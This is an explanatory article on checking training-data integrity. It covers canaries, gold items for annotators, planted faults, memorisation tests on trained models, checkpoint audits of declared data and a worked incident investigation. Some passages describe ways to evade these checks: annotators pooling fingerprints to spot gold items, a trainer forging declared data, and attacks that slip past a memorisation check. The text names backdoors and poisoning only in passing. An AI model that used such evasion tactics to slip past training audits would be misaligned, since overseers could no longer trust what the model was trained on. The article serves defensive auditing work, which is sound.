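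A sensible plan is to put a minimum number of canaries in every source and class, then distribute the rest in proportion to the number of records. Xie and colleagues recommend proportional placement for databases in which customers mostly query the densest regions, since fake rows that no query returns can't reveal anything. The minimum is important for training data because a small source may matter more than its size suggests.

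The canaries' contents should vary as well. A fault that garbles accented letters won't affect a canary written in plain English, and a fault that cuts off long documents won't affect a short message. After repairing a fault, the team can write a canary that would have caught it.

Canaries don't detect new records. Someone can insert a thousand poisoned documents without changing any existing record, so the team still needs row counts and searches for rare strings. Canaries can detect duplication, because they appear twice if a job runs twice. The check should therefore confirm that each canary is present exactly once.

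### Gold items in annotation

The most established canaries are gold items, which annotators label without knowing that the team already has the answers. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) calls them the most common quality check in crowdsourcing, where many people do small paid tasks online. A gold item should have an unambiguous answer and look like the other items. The correct answers should be spread evenly over the options, and no annotator should see the same gold item repeatedly.

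Unlike a canary in a cleaning program, a gold item can come back wrong when nothing has changed, because even careful annotators make mistakes. The team therefore needs an alarm threshold. Suppose annotators label 200 gold items in a batch and normally get 5% wrong. The expected number of errors is 10, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 3.1. The binomial distribution gives the following rates.

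| Alarm at this many errors or more | False-alarm rate | Chance of detecting a rise to 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.4% | 86% |
| 19 | 0.6% | 63% |
| 22 | 0.05% | 35% |

It is reasonable to have someone look at the batch if it has 16 errors and to reject it automatically if it has 22. A script that swapped every label would produce about 190 errors. The calculation assumes errors are independent, so if one annotator answers many of the gold items, the team should check that person's errors separately.

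In *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025), annotators looked at AI-generated images of ambiguous words, such as "bat", and marked which meanings they could see. Each task had a 10% chance of being a gold item, drawn from a pool of about 2,000 gold images, or 2% of the dataset. Annotators gave 57,822 answers to gold items and 438,667 to ordinary ones. The project removed 455 annotators for failing gold items.

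Annotators who answered gold items incorrectly were blocked, possibly after a single mistake. A one-mistake rule would be harsh. Annotators could do up to 200 tasks a day, which would include about 20 gold items, and someone who gets 5% of items wrong has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in 20. Such a rule removes many competent people along with the careless ones, leaving the team with fewer annotators whose error rates it can track over time.

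There is no agreed number of gold items. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) cites a rule of thumb for estimation tasks, which sets the number of gold items at the square root of the number of labels each person provides. Someone who provides 400 labels would get 20 gold items. The paper also describes a study that used one gold item for every four questions, but that study showed annotators their results to train them.

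Hettiachchi and colleagues tried the same kind of feedback with people drawing boxes around faces in photographs. They first tested five standard ways to improve quality, and only the feedback worked. An improved version of it raised accuracy by about 7%. However, once annotators have seen the answer to an item, it can no longer serve as a secret test, so a team needs separate items for training annotators and for detecting changes.

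### Golden questions for preference labels

Gold items are harder to write when annotators choose the better of two chatbot answers, because reasonable people often disagree. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these items should have near-certain answers and the same format as ordinary comparisons. They suggest using between a few tens and a hundred gold items.

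To find candidate golden questions, Liu and colleagues run a reward model over the unlabelled comparisons and keep those where its predicted preference is furthest from 50%. On most of the six datasets, the model agreed with human labels on more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons where its prediction was most confident. Some candidates can still be wrong, and if 5 of 50 golden questions had the wrong answer, a perfect annotator would appear to have a 10% error rate. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts check the candidates, which seems essential if anyone's pay depends on the questions.

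One experiment compared golden questions with instructed checks, which tell the annotator which option to select. For each type, it compared the accuracy on ordinary questions of annotators who answered every check correctly and those who made at least one mistake. The gap was larger with golden questions, so they were better at identifying careful annotators. Instructed checks are easy to recognise, and people can pay attention to them and ignore everything else. The experiment had only 90 annotators, and easy golden questions may still miss people who are careless only with difficult comparisons.

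Adding more questions also helps less than ordinary statistics would suggest. In Liu and colleagues' model, annotators know that a bonus depends on passing the test, so they do just enough work to pass. The variance of the pass-or-fail result would fall exponentially with the number of questions, n, if effort were fixed, but it falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) when annotators adjust their effort. Going from 25 questions to 100 would reduce the variance by a factor of about 2.4.

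### How annotators can recognise gold items

Checco and colleagues showed that annotators working together could identify gold items, even if the items look exactly like the others. Gold pools are small, so each gold item appears more often than an ordinary one. In their scheme, a browser plug-in fingerprints every question a worker sees and sends the fingerprint to a shared server, which counts the fingerprints and shows workers which questions are probably gold.

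A simulation tested the idea by replaying the records of real crowdsourcing jobs. It assumed that every worker used the plug-in and answered carefully only when the plug-in flagged a question. In the larger job, 4.3% of the questions were gold. Once the server had enough data, workers could save about half their time while their accuracy fell by 4%. On average, they stayed above the 70% accuracy needed to keep working.

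This was a simulation, so it doesn't show that annotators do this in practice. If only a tenth of workers had joined in, they would have saved almost no time. Checco and colleagues gave a version of the tool to real workers, who spent longer on flagged questions but didn't neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work improved.

The weakness could still affect real projects. In Kaskov and colleagues' project, annotators saw each gold image about 29 times on average and each ordinary image about four times. There is no evidence that anyone exploited this, but annotators using a shared counter could easily have told the two groups apart. Using a larger pool and retiring each gold item after about as many showings as an ordinary item gets would fix this. In Checco and colleagues' calculations, gold items became much harder to recognize when they made up more than 16% of the questions,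 but few teams could afford that many.

### Planting faults to test the monitors

A planted fault is a known-bad record or batch that should set off an alarm. It tests whether the monitors detect bad data, whereas a canary tests whether the pipeline preserves good data. For example, an engineer could add a record with an age of −1, which a schema check should reject, or multiply all the ages in a copied batch by 24, which a distribution monitor should flag.

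Engineers can estimate a monitor's power offline by damaging old batches on a single computer. Sending a planted fault through the live system also tests whether the monitor is running, whether it reads the right table and whether its alerts reach someone who responds. For example, the live test would reveal that engineers had silenced an alert, which the offline test would miss. The fault should go into a separate copy of the data wherever possible, and someone outside the monitoring team should keep a list of planted faults so that none of them reach training.

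Estimating a monitor's detection rate precisely takes many tests. If a monitor catches 18 of 20 planted faults, its true detection rate for faults of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. To be 95% confident that the rate is above 95%, the team would need the monitor to catch 59 planted faults in a row.

Teams should also plant unusual but harmless data to test for false alarms. *AUDIO* describes how customers can check an outside company that searches their data for outliers. The customer adds artificial records, some that should count as outliers and some that shouldn't, then checks whether the company missed any outliers or reported false ones. For a training-data monitor, a harmless test might be a copied batch with a normal holiday rise in traffic.

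Planted label errors should resemble real mistakes, because random flips are easier to find and would make a monitor look better than it is. Chong and colleagues made more realistic errors from datasets in which several people had labelled each item. One method replaces some final labels with the answers of annotators who disagreed. Another picks one annotator at random and uses all of that person's dissenting labels, then repeats this with other annotators until enough labels are wrong. The second method imitates an annotator who has misunderstood the instructions, which is one of the most likely ways for labels to change unnoticed.

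## Looking for canaries and missing data in the trained model

Canaries that come through the pipeline intact show that the data was sound when training began, but not that the training program used it. The program might skip a file, read last month's version or stop loading one source halfway through. To look for such failures, the team leaves some canaries in the data during training and tests the finished model for them. The test gives some evidence because a model usually predicts text from its training data better than similar text it has never processed.

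The tests compare losses. A language model's loss on a text is −log₂ of the probability it gives that text, so a probability of one in eight gives a loss of 3 bits. A lower loss means a better prediction.

### Exposure

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) tested whether language models memorise private details such as card numbers. They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to 5 MB of financial news and trained a small model on the result. Then they computed the model's loss on the same sentence with every possible nine-digit number. The planted number had the lowest loss, 14.63 bits. The next lowest was 18.56 bits for 281265117, which differs by one digit, so the model gave that number about a fifteenth of the planted number's probability.

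They summarised such results as exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

The planted number ranks first among a billion candidates, so its exposure is 29.9 − 0 = 29.9, the highest possible. If it had ranked 1,000th, its exposure would have been 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9. A number that nobody planted has an even chance of an exposure below 1, because candidates in the bottom half of the ranking all have an exposure below 1.

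The maximum exposure depends on the canary's format. It is about 30 for a nine-digit number and 144 for eight words drawn from a vocabulary of 267,735, so an exposure of 30 would be modest for the eight words.

Computing a billion losses is slow with a large model, so the team can use a random sample of candidates instead. If 10 of 10,000 sampled numbers have a loss at or below the canary's, the exposure is about −log₂(10/10,000), or 10. If none do, the sample shows only that the exposure is probably above about 13. In that case, Carlini and colleagues fit a skewed bell curve to the sampled losses and extrapolate. This works for comparing two ways of training a model, but it relies on the curve being accurate far out in its tail, where there are no samples. Exposure is still in use. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), for example, applies it to models that predict people's movements.

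### Ranking a canary against its held-out twins

Suppose a team wants to know whether the training program used a file of customer emails. The team generates 1,000 random codes, picks one at random and adds a sentence containing it to the file. The other 999 codes are held out of the training data. After training, the team computes the model's loss on the sentence with each of the 1,000 codes.

If the program never read the canary, the model contains no information about which code the team picked. Each code is then equally likely to be the planted one, and the planted code comes first only once in 1,000 times. A first place therefore gives a p-value of 0.001. In general,

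p = (1 + number of twins with a loss at or below the canary's) / (1 + number of twins)

The permutation test for comparing batches uses the same formula. The p-value is also exposure on another scale, because p = 2^(−exposure). An exposure of 10 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, prove that the false-alarm rate of such a rank test is at most k / N, where N is the number of candidates and the test fires if the canary is among the top k. The proof assumes nothing about the model or how the developer trained it, but the team must draw the canary uniformly at random, and the choice must not affect anything else in the training data. Their example is a random string hidden in the code of a news page, where a web crawler will collect it but readers are unlikely to see and repeat it.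 Inside a company, an engineer who pastes the canary into a support ticket could break the second condition if tickets later become training data.

Weak signals from several canaries can add up to strong evidence, even if no single canary stands out. Suppose the team writes 100 pairs of similar canaries and tosses a coin to decide which member of each pair to plant. If training used none of the planted canaries, the planted member should have the lower loss in about 50 pairs. By chance alone, the count would be 60 or more 2.8% of the time, and 65 or more 0.2% of the time.

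The test should use the canary as the training program received it. If the cleaning stage puts all text in lower case, the team should rank the lower-case version against lower-case twins.

### Why ordinary records lack this guarantee

A membership test is meant to determine whether a particular ordinary record was in a model's training data, usually from the model's loss on that record. Zhang and colleagues argue that an outsider cannot know such a test's false-alarm rate. Measuring it would require training the same model many times without the record and counting how often the test still reports the record as present. The outsider doesn't have the developer's data, and retraining a large model even once is too expensive.

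Researchers have tried to get around this by running the test on records they know the model never used, but the comparison is rarely fair. Articles published after the developer collected its data mention newer events, so a model may predict them less well than older articles even if it trained on neither. Choosing articles from just before and just after the collection date reduces this problem. But the stated date may be wrong, and the developer may have copied that website a year earlier, in which case none of the "before" articles were in the data either.

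A lower loss on a published text than on an unpublished draft doesn't show that a model trained on the published text. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this by imagining that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed the Harry Potter books from the training data, the model would still have a lower loss on the real text than on a version about Leo Osborne, because encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan sites also mention Harry Potter. The test would then wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the books.

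Even a fair comparison set wouldn't show how a particular model behaves on a particular record. Suppose that half of all training runs without a record give it a loss of 0 and the other half a loss of 1, while every comparison record always gets a loss of 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 would never flag a comparison record, but its false-alarm rate for this record would be 50%.

A team that controls its own training can avoid most of these problems by choosing ordinary records at random, holding half of them out and comparing the two halves after training. The random draw makes the test valid, so the canaries don't have to look strange. They do have to be distinctive, because the model would learn about a held-out record from a near-copy elsewhere in the training data. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) builds canaries from real records for this kind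 of test. A record qualifies only if its first 60 tokens (words or pieces of words) are at least ten edits away from every 60-token stretch of every other record.

### How often a canary has to appear

The tests so far can show that a model was trained on a canary, but a negative result doesn't rule it out, because the model may have seen the canary in training without learning it. Carlini and colleagues found that whether a model learns a canary depends heavily on how often the canary is repeated and how much other data there is.

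| Model | Times planted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| English–Vietnamese translation, 100,000 sentence pairs | 1 | Exposure of about 10 |
| The same translation model | 4 | Fully memorised |
| Google's Smart Compose, about a billion sequences | 1 | No sign of the canary |
| The same Smart Compose model | 10,000 | Exposure of about 10 |

Smart Compose suggests how to finish sentences in emails. The researchers attribute its low exposure to the vast amount of training data, which meant the model processed each canary less often than a small model that goes through its data many times.

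Training settings also affect how strongly a model memorises a canary. Carlini and colleagues trained two language models with different settings to nearly the same accuracy, and one memorised a canary much more strongly than the other. Nine copies of the canary were enough for them to recover its text from the model that memorised it more strongly.

A canary's trace in the model can also fade during training. When the researchers measured a canary's exposure after each batch, it jumped right after the batch containing the canary, then mostly fell until the next pass through the data. Low exposure in the finished model may therefore only mean that the canary came early, so a team should also test a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) from soon after the canary's batch.

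Repeating a canary may not help, because many text pipelines delete duplicates. Ten identical canaries would become one, and the team would overestimate how likely the model is to learn it. Placing the same code in ten different documents avoids this unless the pipeline also removes shorter repeated passages.

### What it means to find no trace

The team needs calibration runs, in which it knows that the training program used the canaries, to learn whether a missing trace is informative. The share of canaries it detects after these runs is the test's power. Carlini and colleagues advise using exactly the same model, optimiser, settings and number of steps as in the real run, and planting different canaries different numbers of times to see how many copies are enough.

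Suppose the team plants ten canaries in one source and counts each as found if its p-value is below 0.05. In calibration runs, the test finds 80% of canaries when the program uses them. The team treats the source as missing if the test finds three or fewer canaries.

| | Canaries found on average | Chance of finding three or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Program used the source | 8 | 0.09% |
| Program skipped the source | 0.5 | 99.9% |

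With this much power, the result is nearly conclusive either way. If the test found only 10% of used canaries, it would find an average of 1 when the program had used the source and 0.5 when it hadn't. The team would find none 35% of the time in the first case and 60% of the time in the second, so finding none would be only weak evidence that the program hadn't used the source.

These figures optimistically assume that the model learns each canary independently. A lower learning rate, for example, could weaken the model's memory of every canary at once. Canaries in other sources provide a control. If the team detects in the model most of the canaries from nine sources but none from the tenth, a problem with the tenth source is more likely than a general failure to learn. For a fair comparison, the canaries in all ten sources should have the same format and number of copies and appear at similar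 points in training.

If someone left a source out before training began, the team can notice with less work by checking the record counts described earlier. The model test is mainly useful when those counts are correct but the team doubts whether the training program used everything it loaded.

The team also has to measure memorization of the canary's secret code rather than of the fixed words that open it. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) describes a canary whose average loss rose during a language model's further training, with 98% of the change in the opening words. The loss on the code was almost unchanged, and the correct code was still the model's top answer, so the higher average wrongly suggested that the model was forgetting the canary. Ranking the canary against twins with the same opening avoids this error, since the loss on the opening is the same for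 every candidate.

A fall in loss can also give a false positive if the model has learned only the canary's format. The same paper checks for this with decoys, such as the canary sentence with a wrong or shuffled code. If the loss falls as much on the decoys as on the true canary, the model hasn't learned the code.

### Designing canaries that don't interfere

Canaries for this purpose need a part that the team can draw at random. *ContextLeak* (2025) compares three kinds of text: random strings of hexadecimal characters, sequences of rare words, and false statements such as "The sun rises from the west". It tests whether a model reveals examples from its prompt, not its training data, but the same kinds of text can be used as canaries in training. Random strings are the easiest to give twins because a program can generate any number of them. False statements are harder to match because some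 are more plausible than others, and they are the only kind that might mislead the model's users.

Random strings can stand out in ordinary prose, where a cleaning program may delete them as noise, but they blend in with other kinds of data. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) planted 100 canaries in each of four sets of DNA sequences, with between 1 and 20 copies of each canary. Classifiers trained to pick out the canaries did no better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.50.

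Planting many canaries in one training run takes much less compute than training a separate model for each, but canaries can interfere with one another. If two are alike, planting one also lowers the model's loss on the other. An unplanted canary may then look as though it was in the training data, which makes planted canaries harder to distinguish from their unplanted counterparts.

In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) choose canaries to reduce this effect. They use influence functions, which estimate each record's effect on a model. Their program starts with the training image that most affects the model's loss on itself. It then repeatedly adds the image whose effect on itself is largest relative to the strongest effect that any chosen canary has on it. Finally, it adjusts the images so that the model represents them as differently as possible.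 Each canary enters the training data with probability ½, as in the coin-toss design above.

In tests on three standard image datasets, this method produced canaries that were easier to detect than those from earlier methods, and designing them took as little as a hundredth of the computation. The experiments didn't include text. Putting random codes in varied documents is a simpler way to keep text canaries distinct, although a team should confirm in a calibration run that they don't interfere.

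Classifiers need a different kind of canary because they output labels instead of text. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) gave some training images a wrong label and measured how often the trained model predicted that label for them. The canaries made up 1% or 5% of CIFAR-10's training images (500 or 2,500). The study was about resistance to adversarial images, and adding the canaries barely changed the standard measure of it.

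They deliberately picked images that a reference model had almost misclassified. This would be a poor choice for detecting missing data, because the model might give such an image the wrong label even if it never trained on the canary. A team should pick more images than it needs, choose at random which ones to mislabel, and keep the rest out of training as twins for comparison. Even then, 500 wrong labels are a lot to add to the training data for a routine check.

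Text canaries can be much rarer. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) fine-tuned a model to rewrite emails and planted 64 canaries, each linking an email and an invented sender to a secret code. The canaries replaced ordinary rows, so the amount of training stayed at 66,176 rows. Each example appeared four times, so the canaries made up about 0.4% of the data. The researchers chose the learning rate by the model's performance on ordinary held-out emails, without looking at the canaries. A team should do the same in its calibration runs, because settings chosen to make canaries memorable would make the test seem more powerful than it will be in the real run.

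To measure how much canaries disturb training, the team can train at least two calibration models with them and at least two without, then compare the models on ordinary test data. One of each is not enough because even models trained on identical data differ slightly.

### Tracing a whole text dataset

Publishers want to know whether somebody else's model trained on their documents, and their methods could also tell a team whether its own model used a particular dataset. Weinberg (2026), in *SIGIL*, proposes marking a share of the documents before release with one of five kinds of canary:

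- a rare English word, such as "vellichor"
- an invented technical phrase
- an unusual word order
- a made-up claim about the subject
- an identifier in the comments of computer code

The publisher later compares the model's probabilities on texts related to the canaries with those on matched control texts. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the reported detection rate ranges from 33% for a model with 125 million parameters and 0.1% of documents marked to 78% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 10% marked. Code identifiers worked best overall and word order worst, but the differences were small.

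These percentages come from 36,000 simulated trials, and Weinberg trained no models. The simulation draws scores from bell curves and assumes a gap between trained and untrained models based on earlier studies. The results show how well the test would work if the assumed gaps were right. The 5% false-alarm rate is also an assumption unless the publisher chooses at random which texts to plant and which to keep as controls. If an invented phrase sounds more natural than its control, any model would give it a higher probability, even one that never trained on it.

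In *SpectralCanary*, Ho, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) blended a faint copy of one fixed picture into every image of a collection and fine-tuned image generators on the result. A detector then looked for the pattern in new images from each generator. It recognised 91.1% of individual images at a 1% false-alarm rate, averaged over eight test conditions. When the detector used 30 images to decide whether a generator had trained on the marked collection, 94.8% of decisions were correct. In the worst condition, which combined the newer generator with random alterations to the training images, this accuracy fell to 58.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

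A shared pattern is easier to detect than separate canaries because every record reinforces it. But detecting it shows only that the model used a large part of the collection, because the pattern would probably still be detectable if a quarter of the images were missing.

### Comparing declared data with saved checkpoints

Developers of large models routinely save checkpoints during training. If they also record which data the program was supposed to use between each checkpoint and the next, they can test every part of the run without planting canaries.

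*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents such a test for outside auditors. The developer hands over the training data in training order, the settings and the checkpoints, and the auditor checks whether they are consistent. The same check would help a team find its own accidental omissions.

For a record d and a checkpoint W, they define memorisation as

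M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out records at W) − (loss on d at W)

Subtracting the record's loss from the held-out average cancels the model's general improvement. If W₍ᵢ₋₁₎ and Wᵢ are the checkpoints before and after segment i of the data, the jump in memorisation is

ΔM = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, W₍ᵢ₋₁₎)

Suppose the average held-out loss falls from 3.20 to 3.18 over a segment, while the loss on one document in that segment falls from 3.25 to 3.05. Its memorisation goes from −0.05 to 0.13, a jump of 0.18. If the program had skipped the document, its loss should have fallen by about as much as the held-out average, so its jump should have been close to zero.

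Choi and colleagues found that memorisation of each segment of training data was highest on average at the checkpoint right after that segment, then declined gradually. The same pattern appeared when a model went through its data twice, but disappeared when they compared the checkpoints with the data in a different random order.

The gradual decline also helps reveal a switch to a checkpoint from another run, because such a switch abruptly ends memorisation of all the earlier segments. Resuming from the wrong checkpoint after a crash could produce the same break.

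### A bound on skipped data

Single records are noisy, so the test uses the share of records with unusually small jumps. The auditor finds the value that separates the lowest tenth of jumps among held-out records from the rest. By definition, 10% of held-out records fall below it, while few records that the program trained on should. Skipped records behave like held-out ones. If the program skipped a share κ of a segment, at least κ × 10% of the segment's records should therefore fall below the cutoff. Rearranging gives

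κ ≤ (share of the segment's records below the cutoff) / 10%

The table shows the bound for two invented models. In the first, which memorises strongly, only 0.2% of trained records fall below the cutoff, compared with 6% in the second, which memorises weakly.

| Share of segment skipped | Bound with strong memorisation | Bound with weak memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 60% |
| 5% | 7% | 62% |
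| 50% | 51% | 80% |
| 95% | 95% | 98% |

The bound is close to the truth when the model memorises its training data strongly, so a result of 2% nearly rules out a serious omission. With weak memorisation, even a complete segment gets a bound of 60%, and the test can't distinguish it from one with a small gap. A high bound is therefore only a reason to investigate, because, like a missing canary, it may mean that the program skipped the data or that the model didn't learn it well.

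A team looking for a missing source could calculate the bound separately for each source, using held-out records from that source. The loss of a source that supplies 2% of a segment could raise the overall bound by only about two percentage points.

### The GPT-2 and Pythia experiments

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, giving 18 segments. They then removed 5%, 50% or 95% of the data that the developer claimed to have used, and computed the bound from a random 1% of the training data. Over 20 random repetitions, the bound was tight for complete segments and consistently distinguished them even from segments missing 5% of their data.

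They repeated the test on Pythia, a family of models whose developers published the exact order of the training data. The bound worked well for the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, but was not tight for the 70-million-parameter model. For the largest model, the bound stayed at about 5% when no data was missing, even with 5,000 steps between checkpoints, so a developer could save checkpoints less often. Memorisation was weaker towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low. At that stage, the jumps for trained and held-out records overlapped almost completely in the smallest model.

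Added data is harder to detect, because the auditor can't compute the loss on undeclared records. In one GPT-2 segment, the researchers added either 50% more web text or 5% more data consisting of code from GitHub. The memorisation test detected neither addition, but the model's weights moved further than usual during that segment, which made it look suspicious. When the researchers retrained the segment from its starting checkpoint on the declared data alone, the result differed measurably from the saved checkpoint. Retraining also revealed an addition of about 3% to one training segment of the smallest Pythia model.

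The memorisation checks take about 1.3% of the compute used for training. The auditor computes the model's loss on four samples, each 1% of the size of the training data, and computing the loss on a record takes about a third as much compute as training on it (4 × 1% / 3 ≈ 1.3%). If the auditor also retrained one suspicious segment of GPT-2's 18, that would add about 5.6%.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a check that samples so little of the data is almost certain to miss a false declaration if only a few records differ. A 1% sample has an 82% chance of containing none of 20 altered records, and even if it contained one, a single small jump would prove nothing. They say their method can't yet find backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by particular inputs) or small amounts of copyrighted text. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates data as it trains.

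### Making the declared data hard to fake

A dishonest developer could also look for a second dataset that seems to produce the same model. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that a successful forgery of this kind would imply that the model both was and was not trained on certain records.

Choi and colleagues propose preventing this by computing the random seed for training from a hash of the whole dataset. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one record after training would produce a different seed and an entirely different order, which wouldn't match the pattern of memorisation in the checkpoints.

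The random order in which a model saw its training data is useful evidence even without checkpoints. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a model's losses follow the order in which a known training run used its data. For models that hadn't trained in either of two published Pythia orders, every p-value was above 0.1. For a model that had trained in the order being tested, 20 million tokens were enough to bring the p-value below 0.01 with every reference model the researchers tried. The test can link a model to a training run, but a small missing source would hardly affect the result.

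*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) later tested an adapted version of the memorisation check against a trainer trying to evade it, and 86% of the targeted changes to a language model passed. This fits the check's design, since it looks for signs that the model used the declared data and doesn't test whether anything else was done to the model.

In the paper's own method, several independent checkers re-run randomly chosen parts of training and compare the gradients, the directions in which each step adjusts the weights. Different graphics processors round numbers differently, so even an honest re-run doesn't match exactly. The checkers therefore measure the normal differences beforehand and reject anything larger. The attack didn't switch any of the targeted answers when it had to stay within those limits. Checking 5% of the run added 14.3% to the computation for a fine-tuning job that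 adjusted only 24.9 million of the model's parameters. The method needs an honest majority of checkers, and the measured limits may not hold after a large change of model, settings or hardware.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record evidence during training. For every update, a program stores a hash of the data and a short fingerprint of the weights before and after, in a signed chain of records. It also replays a random 1% of updates to check that the declared data leads from one fingerprint to the next. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the method detected added, removed and substituted data. The memorisation check was unreliable for added data in the same tests, as Choi and colleagues had already reported. With Liu and Sharma's method, training the largest model took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

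The chance of catching a fault by random replay is calculated the same way as for planted canaries. If a replay always exposes an altered update, replaying 1% of updates gives a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 299 updates, but only a 10% chance if it affects ten. The faster version of the system also assumes that the trainer can't tamper with the program that signs the records.

Storage is another obstacle, because a checkpoint of a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes. *SciCheck* (2026) reduces the storage needed by publishing a single hash-tree head for all the checkpoints from one pass through the data, then keeping only the segments drawn for checking. The trainer can't alter those checkpoints afterwards without changing the published head.

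A team worried about its own bugs doesn't need most of this protection. It can log which records went into each segment, run the memorisation check on every checkpoint, and retrain only the segments that look wrong.

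## Investigating an alarm

Suppose a company trains a filter for harmful comments. Every month it releases a million new comments, which four outside suppliers have labelled "harmful" or "harmless", and retrains the filter. (The company, its suppliers and all the figures about them in this section are invented.) In the June release, four checks fire:

| Check | Normal | June |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in the football cluster | 3% | 5% |
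| Comments labelled "harmful" | 10% | 11% |
| Labels that a frozen reference classifier disagrees with | 8% | 9% |
| Wrong labels among 2,000 gold items | About 100 | 122 |

The other checks pass. The files match the hashes in the signed manifest, the row count is right, and all 300 canary records planted at collection are present with their text intact.

### Hold retraining and copy the evidence

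The engineer on duty first stops the scheduled retraining, which leaves the model from May in service. Before anyone tries to fix the data, she copies the release, the monitors' output, the code versions and the access logs to storage that the pipeline can't overwrite. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2026), guidance from an industry group, recommends making such copies before containment and documenting every action. A hasty fix can destroy evidence. Importing the labels again, for example, might overwrite the timestamps that show when they changed.

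### Confirm the alarm and rule out a monitor fault

The disagreement monitor runs the reference classifier on a random sample of 100,000 comments. The first sample gave 9.1%, so the engineer draws a second sample from the remaining comments and gets 8.9%. If the first result had been a fluke, the second would probably have been close to 8%. Rerunning the monitor on the first sample couldn't have tested this, because it would have given 9.1% again.

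The monitor already used all 2,000 gold items, so an investigator can't draw a fresh sample of them. Chance alone would produce 122 or more errors less than 2% of the time, so the count is suspicious but not conclusive.

A second sample doesn't rule out a faulty monitor, because both samples go through the same program. The engineer runs the current monitor on the May release and gets 8%, the same as a month ago. If May had also come out at 9%, that would have meant the monitor had changed rather than the data. She also checks the hashes of the classifier and the reference batch, and confirms that nobody has edited the answers to the gold items.

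### Read the signals together

The combination of checks that fired usually narrows the cause. In the table below, "lower accuracy" means a model trained on the release does worse on a trusted, frozen test set.

| Signals | Causes they fit | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Hash mismatch only | Reordered rows, an unrecorded edit, or tampering too small for the other checks | Hashes of individual records |
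| Hash mismatch and missing canaries | An incomplete copy, or deletion after release | Row counts by source |
| Missing canaries, but hashes match | A failed job or stricter filter before release | The canaries' state after each stage |
| Wrong gold labels and label disagreement | Flipped labels, a new guideline or careless annotators | Both rates by supplier, annotator and date |
| Wrong gold labels only | An error in the answer key, or a few careless annotators | The answer key, then each annotator's errors |
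| Input shift and label disagreement, but gold labels are right | New kinds of input that the classifier finds hard | Trusted labels for a sample of the new inputs |
| Label disagreement only | Flips that missed the gold items, or a monitor fault | Last month's data, then a relabelled sample |
| Input shift only | Real drift, a new source or a changed unit | The shift by source and date, then the harm check described earlier |
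| Lower accuracy only | Changed training code, or a data fault that no monitor covers | A model trained on last month's data with the current code |

The matching hashes show that nobody changed the June files after the company signed them, so the change happened earlier. The intact canaries make a widespread fault in collection or cleaning unlikely. The wrong gold labels and higher disagreement suggest a problem with the labels.

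The increase in football comments is a separate change and didn't cause the rise in disagreement. The extra football comments make up 2% of the release, and disagreement has risen by one percentage point. To account for that rise alone, the classifier would have to disagree on 58% of the extra comments. It disagrees on 9% of football comments, the same rate as for other topics. People are writing more about football because a tournament began in June.

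Some teams also reduce false alarms by looking for signals that move together. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations. One team acted on a shift only when several signals moved at once, such as a feature's null rate and the distribution of the model's predictions. This suits faults that affect predictions, but the first row of the table shows why a hash mismatch deserves attention even when no other signal moves.

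### Find where the change is

The engineer now runs the classifier on the whole release and splits the results by supplier, language and date. After each split, she looks further into the group whose rate has risen most.

| Group | Comments | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whole release | 1,000,000 | 9% |
| Supplier C | 250,000 | 12% |
| Supplier C, Arabic | 30,000 | 42% |
| Supplier C, Arabic, June 1–18 | 18,000 | 8% |
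| Supplier C, Arabic, June 19–30 | 12,000 | 92% |

The one-point rise in the release's share of "harmful" labels comes from a group that makes up 1.2% of the release, where the labels are almost completely reversed. Of the group's 24 gold items, 23 have the wrong label, and about nine in ten of its comments are now labelled "harmful". The labels from all 40 annotators in the group changed on the same day, so the cause is more likely to be their software or instructions than one careless person.

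This search can raise false alarms, just as testing many columns can, because four suppliers, ten languages and 30 days make 1,200 groups. When the result is less obvious than 92%, the engineer can search one half of the data and test the suspicious group on the other half.

Software can do some of the searching. *ShapShift* (2026) explains a change in a model's predictions by dividing it among a small set of readable subgroups, and reports how much of the change remains unexplained. The paper evaluates the method on hundreds of real shifts in US census data. However, the method attributes the change to the model's inputs, so in this case it might have found the football comments but would have missed the flipped labels.

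A change that affects every group can also help locate the cause. One team that Leest and colleagues interviewed saw errors in all its customer subgroups, although some had more false positives and others more false negatives. The team took this as an early sign of an internal fault, because an outside event such as a national holiday usually affects some groups more than others. The cause was an outage in another system that theirs depended on.

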